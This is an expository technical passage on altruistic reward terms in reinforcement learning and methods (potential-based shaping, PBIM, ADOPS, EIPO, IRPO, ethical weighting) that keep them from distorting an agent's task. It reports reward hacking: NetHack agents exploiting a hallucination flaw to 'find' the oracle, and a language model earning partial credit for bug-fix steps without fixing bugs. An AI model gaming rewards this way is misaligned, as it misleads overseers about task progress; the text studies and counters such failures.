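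Suppose the parcel robot can flash a lamp to ask for a door to be opened. An open door is worth 1 to it when it is stuck and 0.2 when the door only saves it a detour. If each flash carries a penalty of 0.5, the parcel robot gains from flashing only when it is stuck. Without a penalty, it gains in both cases. A helper whose altruistic term counts each answered signal as a benefit of 1 would then overestimate the benefit of most of its help, and would keep interrupting its own task to open doors.

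Real signals of need can both inform the helper and pressure it. *Effectiveness of multi-component, dynamic begging displays as honest signals of nestling hunger* notes that biologists widely regard begging by young birds as an honest sign of need, but also expect evolution to favour chicks that demand more than their parents are willing to give. *Maynard Smith revisited* points out that in the Sir Philip Sidney game, for most parameter values, it is also stable for the recipient not to signal and for the donor to give anyway. A helper with a high altruistic weight might likewise learn to help whether or not the recipient needs it.

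*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) argues that altruistic agents need protection from exploitation. Its agents give away part of their reward as gifts and adjust the gifts according to how friendly each recipient seems.

Language models already respond to signs of need. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested whether models would console a peer in difficulty or make a sacrifice for it. By the study's criteria, Claude Opus 4.8 showed concern in 38% of cases, and the other models in 27–32%. Claude helped more when a peer expressed more distress, but its behaviour also depended on how the researchers labelled the peer. These models were not trained with an altruistic term, but a peer that learned to exaggerate its distress might still get more help from them.

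Many experiments with altruistic terms can't reveal exploitation because the recipient doesn't learn. The trapped person in Tong and colleagues' experiment never moves, and the second agent in one of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' experiments follows fixed rules.

### Two acceptable rewards with an unacceptable result

Testing each reward separately may not reveal how an agent will behave when it receives both. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro et al., 2023) gives an example from NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. The added reward was based on a language model's assessment of what counts as progress in the game, and was not altruistic.

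NetHack displays short messages such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues showed pairs of these messages to Llama 2, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and asked which message was the better sign of progress. They trained a reward model on its answers to about 500,000 pairs. The reward model then rewarded the agent for the messages it saw, and the reward shrank each time a message was repeated in an episode. Without that reduction, agents in a version of the game scored on points got stuck in endless loops, trying to interact with objects that their controls didn't allow them to use.

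The hardest task was to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. The agent earned a task reward of 50 only when it stood next to the oracle. Klissarov and colleagues multiplied the task reward by 10 and the language model's reward by 0.1, then added them. Agents trained on this sum succeeded about 30% of the time, while agents trained on either reward alone made almost no progress.

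However, these agents almost never left the first level. They survived for thousands of steps until they met a yellow mould, a monster whose flesh causes hallucinations. They killed it, ate it and waited for another monster to approach. They stayed close to that monster without attacking while its appearance kept changing, until it looked like the oracle and the game's code counted the task as complete.

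Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*. The agent learned to fight and survive from the language model's reward, and it needed those skills to exploit the flaw in the task reward. The task reward gave it the incentive to do so. Agents trained on the task reward alone never found the exploit.

The result depended on the wording of the prompt. Klissarov and colleagues gave the language model a second prompt with nearly the same meaning. Among other small changes, they replaced the word "description" with "message" and asked the model to comment on its uncertainty. Agents trained on the resulting reward went down through the dungeon to look for the real oracle. When the task was to score points, the two prompts led to about the same performance. Klissarov and colleagues also tried the original prompt with a task that counted as solved only if the agent was not hallucinating.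 Agents still solved it, but less often.

Unlike the door-holding agent, which sacrificed task reward, this agent increased its task return while its behaviour moved away from what the designer meant by finding the oracle. An altruistic term could have a similar effect in the ten-door building. Suppose a sensor gives the helper the task reward whenever any robot enters the target room. A helper trained only on the task reward might never discover that another robot can trigger it. A helper that had learned to open doors for the parcel robot could send that robot into the room and collect the reward without going there itself.

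### When the helper stops looking

In the cases so far, the helper found the best policy for its combined reward, but that policy was not the intended one. An altruistic term can also do harm when the best policy is still to complete the task, because the helper may settle for altruistic reward before it finds the task reward.

At $b = 0.1$, going to the target room is worth 0.91 and holding the door forever is worth only 0.5. But a Q-learning helper that has never entered the target room has no estimate of its value. The helper's only positive estimates come from holding the door, so in every room on the route it rates the doors back to the hall highest.

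Suppose the helper takes a random action on 10% of steps. In the hall it has five actions, which are going through one of four doors or holding one open, so it takes the onward door on one step in 50. In each later room it takes the onward door on one step in 40. It would need about $10^{16}$ steps on average to reach the target room, compared with 1.4 million for a helper that has no altruistic term and chooses doors at random. A smaller weight on the altruistic term would not solve this, because any positive estimate is higher than zero.

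*Scheduled Intrinsic Drive* tests a similar trap in a 3D maze. One corridor contains apples worth 0.05 each, and the other ends in a single reward of 1. The apples are part of the task reward, but they distract the agent as frequent rewards for helping could. Only one method, which trained a separate policy for exploration, learned to reach the large reward in every run.

Novelty bonuses can distract an agent from its task. In an example from Chen, Hong and colleagues, every part of a map is new to the agent, so it can collect bonuses by following a corridor that leads away from the task rewards. They found that a novelty bonus greatly improved scores in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are sparse, but greatly reduced them in another Atari game, James Bond. Viteri and colleagues show that rewarding an agent for its own empowerment can also lead it to gather less useful information than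 it could have.

The same thing can happen when researchers train language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an attempt to train a 14-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs. Every attempt the model made earned zero reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The developers added partial credit for editing files, running tests and producing code changes, and the model learned to do more of these things without fixing the bugs. Frequent altruistic rewards could similarly make the total reward rise steadily during training without any progress on the task.

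### When a departure from the task is right

A lower task return may be justified when the altruistic term is more than a training aid, especially if the task reward omits some harm to others.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give a clear example in which two agents share one key and each has to make a box in a workshop. Each agent loses 1 per step, and the second agent loses 100 if it can't finish because the first has left with the key. The table shows the returns under the best policy at each weight.

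| Weight $b$ | What the helper does | Helper's return | Second agent's return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

Returning the key is a mistake by the helper's own task reward because it takes an extra step, but it saves the second agent 90 steps, and few designers would want the helper to leave with the key. When the altruistic weight is above 1, the helper spends another 8 steps to save the second agent 8, and it is much less clear that anyone would want that.

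A very high weight can make the helper sacrifice more than its help is worth, even when it estimates the benefit perfectly. In another example from the same paper, a neighbour loses 20 whenever someone walks through their garden. With a weight of 1 on the neighbour, the helper takes a longer path. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 on a fence, more than twice the loss the fence prevents, and the fence also forces a third agent to take a longer path.

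NetHack's scoring has a similar omission. The player starts with a pet, and killing it earns points and stops it from making kills the player could have scored. Agents that Klissarov and colleagues trained on the score killed their pet 99.4% of the time. Agents trained only on the language model's reward, not the score, killed it 33.4% of the time, with a margin of about 25 points, and still got higher scores.

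In their test for interference, Krakovna and colleagues assume that the agent should leave its default behaviour only to complete its task. By that definition, a robot that frees someone from a vat is interfering just as much as one that takes someone's sushi. The test can detect that an added reward changes what the agent does to the world, but not whether the change is an improvement. To decide that, the designer has to compare the recipient's real gain, at the weight the designer thinks it deserves, with the lost task return and any losses to others.

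### Signs of distortion

Each kind of distortion needs its own measurement, because some of them leave the task return or the altruistic reward looking healthy.

| Distortion | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Task abandoned or delayed | Success rate and time to finish at several weights | Success suddenly disappears, or it stays high while the time to finish grows |
| Helpful act repeated for reward | Number of rewarded acts and the recipient's actual reward | The number of acts rises but the recipient's reward doesn't |
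| Need created | How often the recipient needs help, with the helper active and with it standing still | The recipient needs help more often when the helper is active |
| Proxy raised without benefit | The altruistic term and the recipient's actual reward during training | The term keeps rising after the recipient's reward has levelled off or fallen |
| Recipient exploits the helper | Help given when the experimenter varies need and signals separately | Help depends on the signal and not on the need |
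| Flaw in the task reward exploited | Success by a second definition that training did not use | The agent succeeds by the original definition but not by the second |
| Learning stopped too early | Combined return of the learned policy and of a known way to do the task | The known way earns more |

The last comparison distinguishes a helper that failed to learn the best policy from one whose reward favors the wrong behavior. At $b = 0.1$, a helper that holds the door earns 0.5, while going directly to the room would earn 0.91, so the helper stopped exploring too early. At $b = 0.3$, holding the door earns 1.5, more than the direct route, so more exploration would not bring the helper back to the task.

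Designers often compare an agent trained with an added reward to one trained on the task reward alone. When the task reward is sparse, the agent trained on it alone may score zero, so even a badly distorted helper will look like an improvement. The hallucinating NetHack agents looked like a success by this standard. Where possible, the designer should also compare the helper with a policy known to do the task properly, such as one that imitates a human demonstration.

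The effect on bystanders needs to be measured separately, for example by comparing empowerment, as Yang and colleagues did. In one of their layouts, the helper arranged boxes to leave a narrow gap and stood in it until the user came that way. Measuring only the user's results would not have revealed that the bystander couldn't get past.

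## Can distortion be prevented without losing the benefit?

A helper holds a door forever because it earns more reward at every step. The designer can remove that incentive by rewarding only changes in the recipient's situation, so the helper gains reward when the situation improves and loses it when the situation worsens. If the amounts are set correctly, the gains and losses cancel, and the best policy is the same as it would be without the altruistic reward.

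### Paying for changes

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the right amounts. The designer gives every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, its potential. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the task reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over a path of $N$ steps through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the discounted total of these extra rewards is

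$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\big]+\dots+\big[\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})\big] = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last terms remain. If the task goes on indefinitely, $\gamma^N$ shrinks to zero and leaves $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't influence its starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same. The same argument works from any later state $s$, where the value of each action changes from $Q(s,a)$ to $Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)$, so the best action doesn't change.

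Suppose the potential is 1 while the parcel robot's door is open and 0 while it is closed, with $\gamma=0.99$. Opening the door earns the helper $0.99\times1-0=0.99$. Every later step with the door open costs it $1-0.99\times1=0.01$. If the door stays open forever, the discounted total is

$$0.99-0.01\,(0.99+0.99^2+0.99^3+\dots)=0.99-0.99=0$$

Closing the door carries a penalty of 1. If the helper closes it one step after opening it, that penalty is discounted to 0.99 at the time of opening, so repeatedly opening and closing the door earns nothing either. Multiplying the potential by a weight $b$ doesn't change this. The helper that abandoned its task at $b=0.19$ would now have no reason to do so at any weight.

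Without discounting, the intuition is that the added rewards must sum to zero around any loop of states (Brown University lecture slides, 2024). Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If the designer knows nothing more about the environment, any added reward that isn't potential-based could make a worse policy look best.

In a task that ends, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ can distort the helper's behaviour. Suppose the helper takes one extra step to open the parcel robot's door, then walks ten steps to its target room. The extra step lowers its task return by 0.009. If the episode ends with the door open, the helper keeps $0.99^{11}b$, or about $0.9b$, so any weight $b$ above 0.01 makes the extra step worthwhile. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, credit a 2017 paper by Grzes with the solution of setting the potential to zero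 at the last step of every episode. The helper then loses the open door's potential as it enters the room, and the total shaping reward is zero again.

### How a reward that cancels can speed up learning

An added reward that cancels out can still change what the agent tries first. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this kind of reward makes the same updates as a learner without it that has the potential added to its starting value estimates. Ordinary Q-learning stalls in the ten-door building because all its estimates start at zero, and a good potential gives it better starting estimates.

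Ng and colleagues suggested using the optimal value of each state as its potential, if the designer knows it. In the building, choosing the onward door would earn the helper 0 at every step before the last. Going back to the hall from a room six doors in would immediately earn the helper −0.066, whereas the task reward alone gives 0 for both choices. But a designer who can calculate these values has already solved the task.

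The more closely an altruistic potential resembles those optimal values, the more it speeds up learning. The number of rooms the parcel robot can reach is a valid potential, since it depends only on where the robot is and which doors are open. If this number rises as the helper opens doors along its own route, the helper starts with useful expectations. If it rises mostly when the helper opens the cupboard off the hall, the helper will waste time there before the small penalties for each later step correct its estimates. The best policy is the same in both cases, but the helper may take much longer to find it in the second.

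### Taking the bonus back at the end

Many intrinsic rewards don't fit this form because they depend on more than the current state. A count-based bonus for entering a room depends on how often the agent has been there, and a bonus computed by a neural network changes as the network learns. Some altruistic terms, such as a running total of the recipient's recent rewards, have the same problem.

Forbes and colleagues' method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), converts such rewards without requiring the designer to find a potential. The agent receives its bonus $F_t$ as usual at every step except the last. At the last step of an $N$-step episode, it instead receives

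$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}$$

This subtracts every earlier bonus. Dividing by powers of $\gamma$ makes up for the extra discounting of the later subtraction, so the subtraction and the bonuses cancel exactly when both are discounted to the start of the episode.

The helper in the earlier example had a 100-step limit, held a door for 90 steps and then walked to its room. At $b=0.3$, it receives 0.015 per step for holding the door, or 1.35 in all. PBIM subtracts 2.4 at the last step. The helper's total return is then its task return of 0.37, so going straight to the room is again better, with a return of 0.91.

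The guarantee assumes that the episode ends and that the bonus at each step doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. If the episode never ended, a helper could hold a door forever and never have to give back its bonus. Forbes and colleagues say that most novelty bonuses meet the second condition but that empowerment does not, because it is calculated from future actions. For the parcel robot, a count of the rooms it can reach through doors that are already open would meet the condition, but a measure of its options that assumed the helper would open more doors might not.

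If the bonus is always positive, taking it back at the end of an episode also makes ending the episode look bad, and in the ten-door building an episode ends when the helper succeeds. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the average bonus at each step, so that the expected amount taken back is zero.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalise the method by letting the training code take back each bonus after a fixed delay. They tested several versions in DoorKey, an eight-by-eight grid where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The task reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and the bonus was for visiting less familiar states. The table shows how many million steps each agent needed to learn the task, and how many steps it then took to reach the goal. The corrected agents had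 the average bonus subtracted, except where noted.

| Added reward | Weak bonus, $\gamma=0.99$: learning time | Weak bonus: steps to goal | Strong bonus, $\gamma=0.995$: learning time | Strong bonus: steps to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.95 | 35.9 | Never learned | – |
| Plain bonus | 1.46 | 37.3 | 6.07 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 1.67 | 36.4 | 1.26 | 51.2 |
| PBIM, average not subtracted | 2.29 | 37.1 | Never learned | – |
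| Repaid after 10 steps | 1.85 | 36.8 | 1.19 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 0.87 | 36.9 | 1.67 | 37.5 |

When the bonus was strong, the agent that kept it wandered around collecting it and took far longer than necessary to reach the goal. PBIM shortened the trip to 51 steps, but other agents in the same setting took 38 or fewer. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but the agent may not find it within its ten million training steps.

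With the weak bonus, PBIM was slightly slower than the plain bonus. Forbes and colleagues suggest an agent may learn that the bonus is worthless before it solves the task. Each row also seems to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the game, so small differences between rows mean little.

The original PBIM paper also tested a task in which the agent walks along a cliff to a goal. With a standard novelty bonus, the agent never reached the goal. With PBIM and the average subtracted, it did as well as an agent with no bonus, which shows that the method can neutralise a harmful bonus. In a longer version, where a bonus might be useful, agents with PBIM did significantly better than agents with no bonus over ten runs, but no agent learned to reach the goal reliably.

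### Changing the bonus only when it would change the decision

These methods work less well in long episodes. With $\gamma=0.99$, a bonus of 1 at the first step leads to an offsetting penalty of about 23,000 at step 1,000. In Montezuma's Revenge, where episodes are long, an agent trained with PBIM never scored a point. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this failure to the size of the penalty.

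An alternative, ADOPS, lets the agent keep its bonus unless that would change which actions are best for the task. Some actions can therefore earn a larger total bonus than others, whereas potential-based methods make the total the same whatever the agent does.

ADOPS needs separate estimates of the task value and the bonus value. It compares the combined value of an action with the combined value of the current state under the agent's policy:

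$$\text{gap} = \underbrace{V_{\text{task}}(s)+V_{\text{bonus}}(s)}_{\text{state}} - \underbrace{\big[Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)+F+\gamma V_{\text{bonus}}(s')\big]}_{\text{action}}$$

If an action is worse than the policy's average for the task but at least average with the bonus included, the training code lowers the bonus until the action is slightly below average overall. If the action is at least average for the task but below average with the bonus included, the code raises the bonus until the action is average overall. Otherwise, it leaves the bonus unchanged.

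Suppose the helper is in a room with a task value of 0.90 and an expected future bonus of 0.05, so the state is worth 0.95. Holding a door has a task value of 0.87 but would bring 0.10 in present and future bonuses, for a total of 0.97. ADOPS cuts the bonus by slightly more than 0.02, which brings the total just below 0.95. If holding the door had a task value of 0.84, the total would be 0.94 and the helper could keep the whole bonus.

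This is compatible with Ng and colleagues' converse, which concerns added rewards that must be safe in any environment. ADOPS uses value estimates from the agent's particular environment. It doesn't require episodes to end, and the bonus can depend on future actions. It assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training won't settle on a policy that changing one action in one state would clearly improve.

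Forbes and colleagues compared the methods in Montezuma's Revenge, using the random network distillation bonus of Burda and colleagues. They ran most methods 20 times, the delayed-repayment methods ten times and each version of PBIM once. Delayed repayment scored significantly lower than the plain bonus. Fading the bonus to zero by the middle of training worked well at first, but scores fell sharply as the bonus approached zero, and they never recovered, apparently because the agent still needed the bonus to keep what it had learned. ADOPS outperformed all of these corrections, and a version that phased in the ADOPS correction during training also beat the plain bonus ($p=0.038$).

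Phasing in the correction makes sense because the value estimates are poor at first. Phasing would also suit an altruistic term, but ADOPS could not detect that holding doors was delaying a success the helper had not yet discovered.

### When the recipient learns too

With several learners, the equivalent of an optimal policy is a Nash equilibrium. Forbes and colleagues cite a proof by Devlin and Kudenko that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged. But many games have more than one equilibrium, and the proof doesn't show which one the agents will reach.

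In the stag hunt, an altruistic term that gave half the weight to the partner's payoff halved the confidence an agent needed before it would hunt. A potential-based term can't lower that threshold, because it adds the same amount to the values of both hunting and foraging.

Shaping can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach by changing what they do early in training. In the grid version, the designer could give higher potentials to states where both agents are near the stag. The agents would then go there more often at a stage when they might otherwise learn to stay away, giving them more chances to catch the stag together. But a poorly chosen altruistic potential could encourage each agent to keep its partner away from the stag, for example by treating the partner as better off whenever it was far from danger. The pair would then be more likely to settle on foraging, which is also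 an equilibrium.

A lasting altruistic term with a high enough share of the reward removes the foraging equilibrium in some stag hunts, which potential-based shaping cannot do because it preserves every equilibrium.

### Making the best task return a constraint

Another approach keeps the altruistic reward but requires the final policy to be among the best at the task. Chen and colleagues, who showed how novelty bonuses can distract an agent, proposed this in a method called Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO). For an altruistic term with weight $b$, their problem would be

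$$\max_\pi\; J_{\text{task}}(\pi)+b\,J_{\text{alt}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)=J^*_{\text{task}}$$

where $J$ is expected return and $J^*_{\text{task}}$ is the highest possible task return. The agent doesn't know that maximum, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone to estimate it. It also replaces the constraint with a penalty, whose strength $\alpha$ the training code adjusts:

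$$\min_{\alpha\ge0}\;\max_\pi\;\Big[J_{\text{task}}(\pi)+b\,J_{\text{alt}}(\pi)+\alpha\big(J_{\text{task}}(\pi)-J^*_{\text{task}}\big)\Big]$$

Training alternates between the two policies:

1. The mixed policy, which is trained on both rewards, gathers experience. The training code uses it to improve the task-only policy.
2. The task-only policy gathers experience. The code uses it to improve the mixed policy, with the task reward multiplied by $1+\alpha$.
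3. The code compares the two policies' task returns. If the mixed policy's is lower, $\alpha$ rises. If it is higher, $\alpha$ falls.

When $b=0.3$, for the helper that can hold a door forever, holding the door is worth 1.5 and going to its room is worth 0.91. Going to the room becomes better once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.64.

This only works if the task-only policy can reach the room. If neither policy has ever reached it, both have a task return of zero, and a helper that holds the door forever appears to satisfy the constraint. In a small navigation test, Chen and colleagues' agent prioritised novelty for roughly the first half-million steps, found the task reward, and then gave the task more weight. The novelty bonus had helped the agent find the task reward, but rewards for holding a door in the hall would not help it do so.

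Chen and colleagues also tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. An ordinary novelty bonus had an estimated 0.49 probability of outperforming the task reward alone, so it was about as likely to hurt as to help. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of outperforming the task reward alone and a 0.59 probability of outperforming a bonus that faded out on a fixed schedule. In most games $\alpha$ rose during training, but in a few, such as Carnival, it fell and performance improved late in training. This may explain why fading the bonus on a fixed schedule worked less well.

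EIPO's gains came mainly from games where novelty is a distraction. On games where the novelty bonus already helped, EIPO's average score was 436, compared with 427 for the best version of the ordinary bonus, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost completely. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used a different novelty bonus. These results are therefore better evidence that a constraint can prevent distortion than that it can help an agent find a sparse reward.

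### Using the bonus only to explore

*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (Cho and Tran, 2026) uses intrinsic rewards without adding them to the task reward. Its method, IRPO, makes several copies of a base policy, gives each copy a few updates on a different intrinsic reward, and measures how well each does at the task. It then updates the base policy using only the task reward the copies earned, with more weight on the more successful copies. In effect, IRPO looks for a base policy that a few updates on an intrinsic reward can turn into a good solution.

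The calculation passes the task reward's gradient backwards through the copies' updates. A gradient is the direction of change in the policy's parameters that would raise the return fastest. In a sparse task, the ordinary gradient is close to zero because the base policy rarely succeeds. A copy that has explored further may succeed more often, so its gradient is more informative.

Cho and Tran tested IRPO in nine sparse-reward environments, including mazes, a robot arm and a simulated four-legged robot, with ten runs each. IRPO had the highest final performance in seven and roughly tied with other methods in the other two. A method that added a novelty bonus to the task reward did at best slightly better than ordinary training in the three simplest environments, and failed completely with the robot arm. Some simpler methods learned faster at first in several environments, but most ended with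 lower returns.

IRPO's gradient is biased, and the method can reach the optimum only if some copy can reach it from some base policy in the allotted number of updates. Cho and Tran used five updates per copy because two gave too little exploration and ten used more experience without improving the result. Switching to the ordinary gradient once the agent had started to succeed should have removed the bias, but it made performance worse.

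An altruistic term could serve as one of several intrinsic rewards in IRPO, alongside novelty. If opening doors for the parcel robot led a copy toward the target room, that copy would influence the base policy more. If it kept the copy near the hall, the copy would have little influence once another copy had succeeded. IRPO is therefore attractive when the designer doesn't know whether the altruistic term will help. However, Cho and Tran found that the choice of rewards matters. Replacing their intrinsic rewards with random ones lowered performance in one maze but hardly affected it in another.

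### What happens to the altruism

All these experiments used exploration bonuses, so they don't show how much an altruistic term would help under the same corrections. If a correction preserves the task's optimal policies, an optimal helper won't do anything altruistic that lowers its task return, however large the altruistic weight was during training. For example, stopping to hold a door lowers the helper's task return, so an optimal helper would walk past.

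EIPO's constraint allows slightly more altruism than potential-based shaping or ADOPS. Suppose two routes to the target room are equally long, but one passes through a door that the parcel robot needs. With shaping or ADOPS, the helper has no reason to prefer either route. EIPO's constraint permits both, so the altruistic term can determine which one the helper takes. The helper will do favours that don't lower its task reward, but it won't delay its task by even one step to do them.

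A designer could loosen the constraint and let the helper give up a fixed fraction of its best task return. With a limit of 5%, its task return must be at least 0.868. Holding the door for five steps gives 0.869, which meets the limit, but holding doors for ten steps gives 0.83, which does not. Such a limit may be easier to choose than a weight because the designer can set it without knowing the scale of the altruistic reward. Chen and colleagues did not test this approach, and it would still require a good estimate of the best task return.

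### Putting the recipient first

If the recipient's benefit matters more than the task, the designer can reverse the priority. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021) introduced a way to do this with a formal guarantee for a single agent. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends it to several agents. Each agent receives an individual reward and an ethical reward, which penalises breaking rules and rewards praiseworthy acts. A policy is *ethical* if it earns the highest possible ethical return, and *ethical-optimal* if it also earns the highest individual return among ethical policies.

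The agent doesn't need a special learning algorithm to follow this priority. If an ethical policy exists, there is a finite weight $w_e$ such that any policy that maximises

$$V_{\text{individual}} + w_e\,V_{\text{ethical}}$$

is ethical-optimal. Every ethical policy is already the best when only the ethical return counts. In a finite environment, there are finitely many fixed rules for choosing actions, so there is a gap between the best ethical return and the next best. A large enough weight makes that gap count for more than anything the agent could gain on its individual reward. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) uses the same result to train an agent with two value functions, one for its own goal and one for following norms.

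The helper's behavior depends on how the designer defines the ethical return. If the ethical return is the parcel robot's full return, the ethical-optimal helper holds doors for ten steps instead of five, the same poor trade-off that any weight above 4.6 produced in the earlier comparison of weights. If the designer instead gives one ethical point when the parcel arrives, with no discount for delay, holding the door for five steps earns that point with the least loss to the task, and a weight of 0.045 is enough. Putting the recipient first is therefore safer when the designer can state a requirement that the helper can fully meet than when the goal is to maximize some quantity.

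Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed their multi-agent method for situations where only some of the agents need to act, such as when several people pass someone drowning in a pond. The method first works out how the agents should behave together, then finds a weight that makes this behaviour an equilibrium. They demonstrated it in a game where agents gather apples to survive, but some are better at it than others. The agents can put apples into a donation box or take them out. With the computed weight, each agent learned on its own when to donate and when to take, and they all survived. Survival depended on collecting apples regularly, so the game did not test the method with a sparse task reward.

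*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer version that handles several values in a chosen order. In its example, a self-driving car weighs safety, comfort and achievement, where achievement is the car's own task. The car behaves differently depending on the order, so a designer can place the task below one value and above another.

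These guarantees assume that the ethical reward is correct. If it is a proxy that the helper can raise without benefiting anyone, weighting it above everything else makes the problem worse. The weight is also hard to calculate when the task is sparse. The 2021 method uses a form of value iteration, which computes the returns of good policies from a description of the environment. A designer who could run it on the ten-door building would already know the way to the target room. Without that description, the designer might choose a very large weight to be safe, and the helper could then learn to open doors and never find its own reward.

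### Choosing a method

| What the designer wants | Suitable method | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Faster learning with no change to the task, when the benefit depends only on the current state | Potential-based shaping | The potential is zero when the episode ends |
| The same, when the benefit depends on past events | PBIM or delayed repayment | Episodes are short |
| The same, in long episodes | ADOPS, phased in | Estimates of task value become accurate |
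| Exploration help from several possible rewards | IRPO | At least one reward leads toward the task |
| Help whenever it costs the task nothing | EIPO | The task-only policy can find the task reward |
| Help up to a fixed loss of task return | EIPO with a looser constraint | The designer can estimate the best task return |
| A set exchange rate between benefit and task return | A fixed weight $b$ | Both rewards keep a constant scale |
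| A duty that comes before the task | An ethical weight | The helper can fulfil the duty completely |

A designer can combine these methods, because each guarantee holds for whatever reward the designer treats as the real objective. If the designer wants the helper to give the parcel robot's deliveries half the weight of its own success, they can add the delivery reward to the task reward at $b=0.5$ and treat the sum as the objective. A potential based on the number of rooms accessible to the parcel robot can then speed up learning without changing the best policy for that sum. The helper would still stop to hold the door, since that raises its combined return from 0.91 to 1.32, but it would gain nothing from opening doors that aren't needed for a delivery.

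## Would an agent trained this way come to care about others?

If training goes well, a helper that earns reward for the parcel robot's deliveries will learn to assist with them, but this doesn't show whether it cares about them. The training code uses the reward to adjust the helper's network, and the finished network may pursue something else that correlated with the reward during training. The difference matters when the helper faces a situation that wasn't in training, or when the designer removes the altruistic term.

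Here, caring about the recipient means choosing actions because they make the recipient better off. This definition doesn't require the helper to feel anything, and the experiments below don't test whether it does.

### What reward does to a network

Policy-gradient training makes rewarded actions more likely, using the reward only as a multiplier when it calculates the update. The network doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or contain any concept of it. If the helper opened a door because its network detected a robot waiting on the other side, the update strengthens that detection and its connection to opening the door. Training with reward can therefore give an agent a goal other than getting reward.

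If the altruistic term rewards each delivery, and every delivery during training requires the helper to open a door, helpers with three different goals would behave identically and receive the same reward. The table shows how they would differ after training, assuming that their networks no longer change and that they can detect when the altruistic term has been removed.

| Helper's goal | Closed door off the parcel robot's route | Box blocking the route | Switch that pays the reward without a delivery | Altruistic term removed |
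|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open doors | Opens it | Ignores it | Ignores it | Keeps opening doors |
| Deliveries | Ignores it | Moves it | Ignores it | Keeps helping |
| Reward | Ignores it | Moves it | Presses it | Stops helping |

All three helpers earn the same reward, so selecting for high reward doesn't favour the one whose goal is reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but it produced people who want food, friends and children, and few people try to have as many descendants as they can.

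A helper that values deliveries and understands its own training might even avoid the switch on purpose. It could foresee that if it pressed the switch, the training code would strengthen switch-pressing, and it would assist with fewer deliveries in future.

Q-learning provably finds the policy with the highest return, which would include pressing the switch, but only if the agent tries every action in every state again and again. A real robot that did this would soon break, so convergence proofs like this one do not seem to contradict the argument in practice.

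The argument is weaker for an agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, because that agent is designed to aim at reward. It may also be weaker for a language model, which is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its reward training begins and so may already have thoughts about reward that the training could strengthen. Even where the argument holds, it only partly reassures the designer, because a helper that doesn't come to value reward could come to value open doors as easily as deliveries.

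### What would count as evidence of caring

The table suggests two tests. The first is to remove the altruistic term, which distinguishes a helper that values reward from the others. The second is to put the helper in new situations, which distinguishes one that values deliveries from one that values open doors. A helper that passes only one test might be acting out of habit or working for the reward.

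An agent may have selfish reasons to keep helping after the altruistic reward stops. In the stag hunt, for example, once a pair has settled on hunting the stag together, each does better by continuing than by switching alone. Continued help is better evidence that the agent cares about others when it lowers the agent's own task return, as holding a door for the parcel robot does.

It also matters whether the helper is still learning. If the designer removes the altruistic term and stops training, the network can't change, so any habit of helping will persist. If training continues on the task reward alone, every update pushes the helper to stop doing favours that slow it down. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Social drives 1*, argues that the same happens in people, whose brains never stop learning. In his account, people unlearn a desire when it no longer predicts reward.

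### A learner whose caregiver leaves

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, tested what happens to rewarded behaviour when the reward stops but learning continues. In their model, drawn from child development, a caregiver rewards a learner for good behaviour and later leaves.

In the first task, the learner moved around a five-by-five grid containing a green square and three obstacles. The only task reward was a penalty of 0.045 for each step forward, and the caregiver added 0.4 when the learner reached the square. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left, and the learner soon stopped going to the square. With only the task reward left, the best policy was to stay in place, since turning on the spot carried no penalty.

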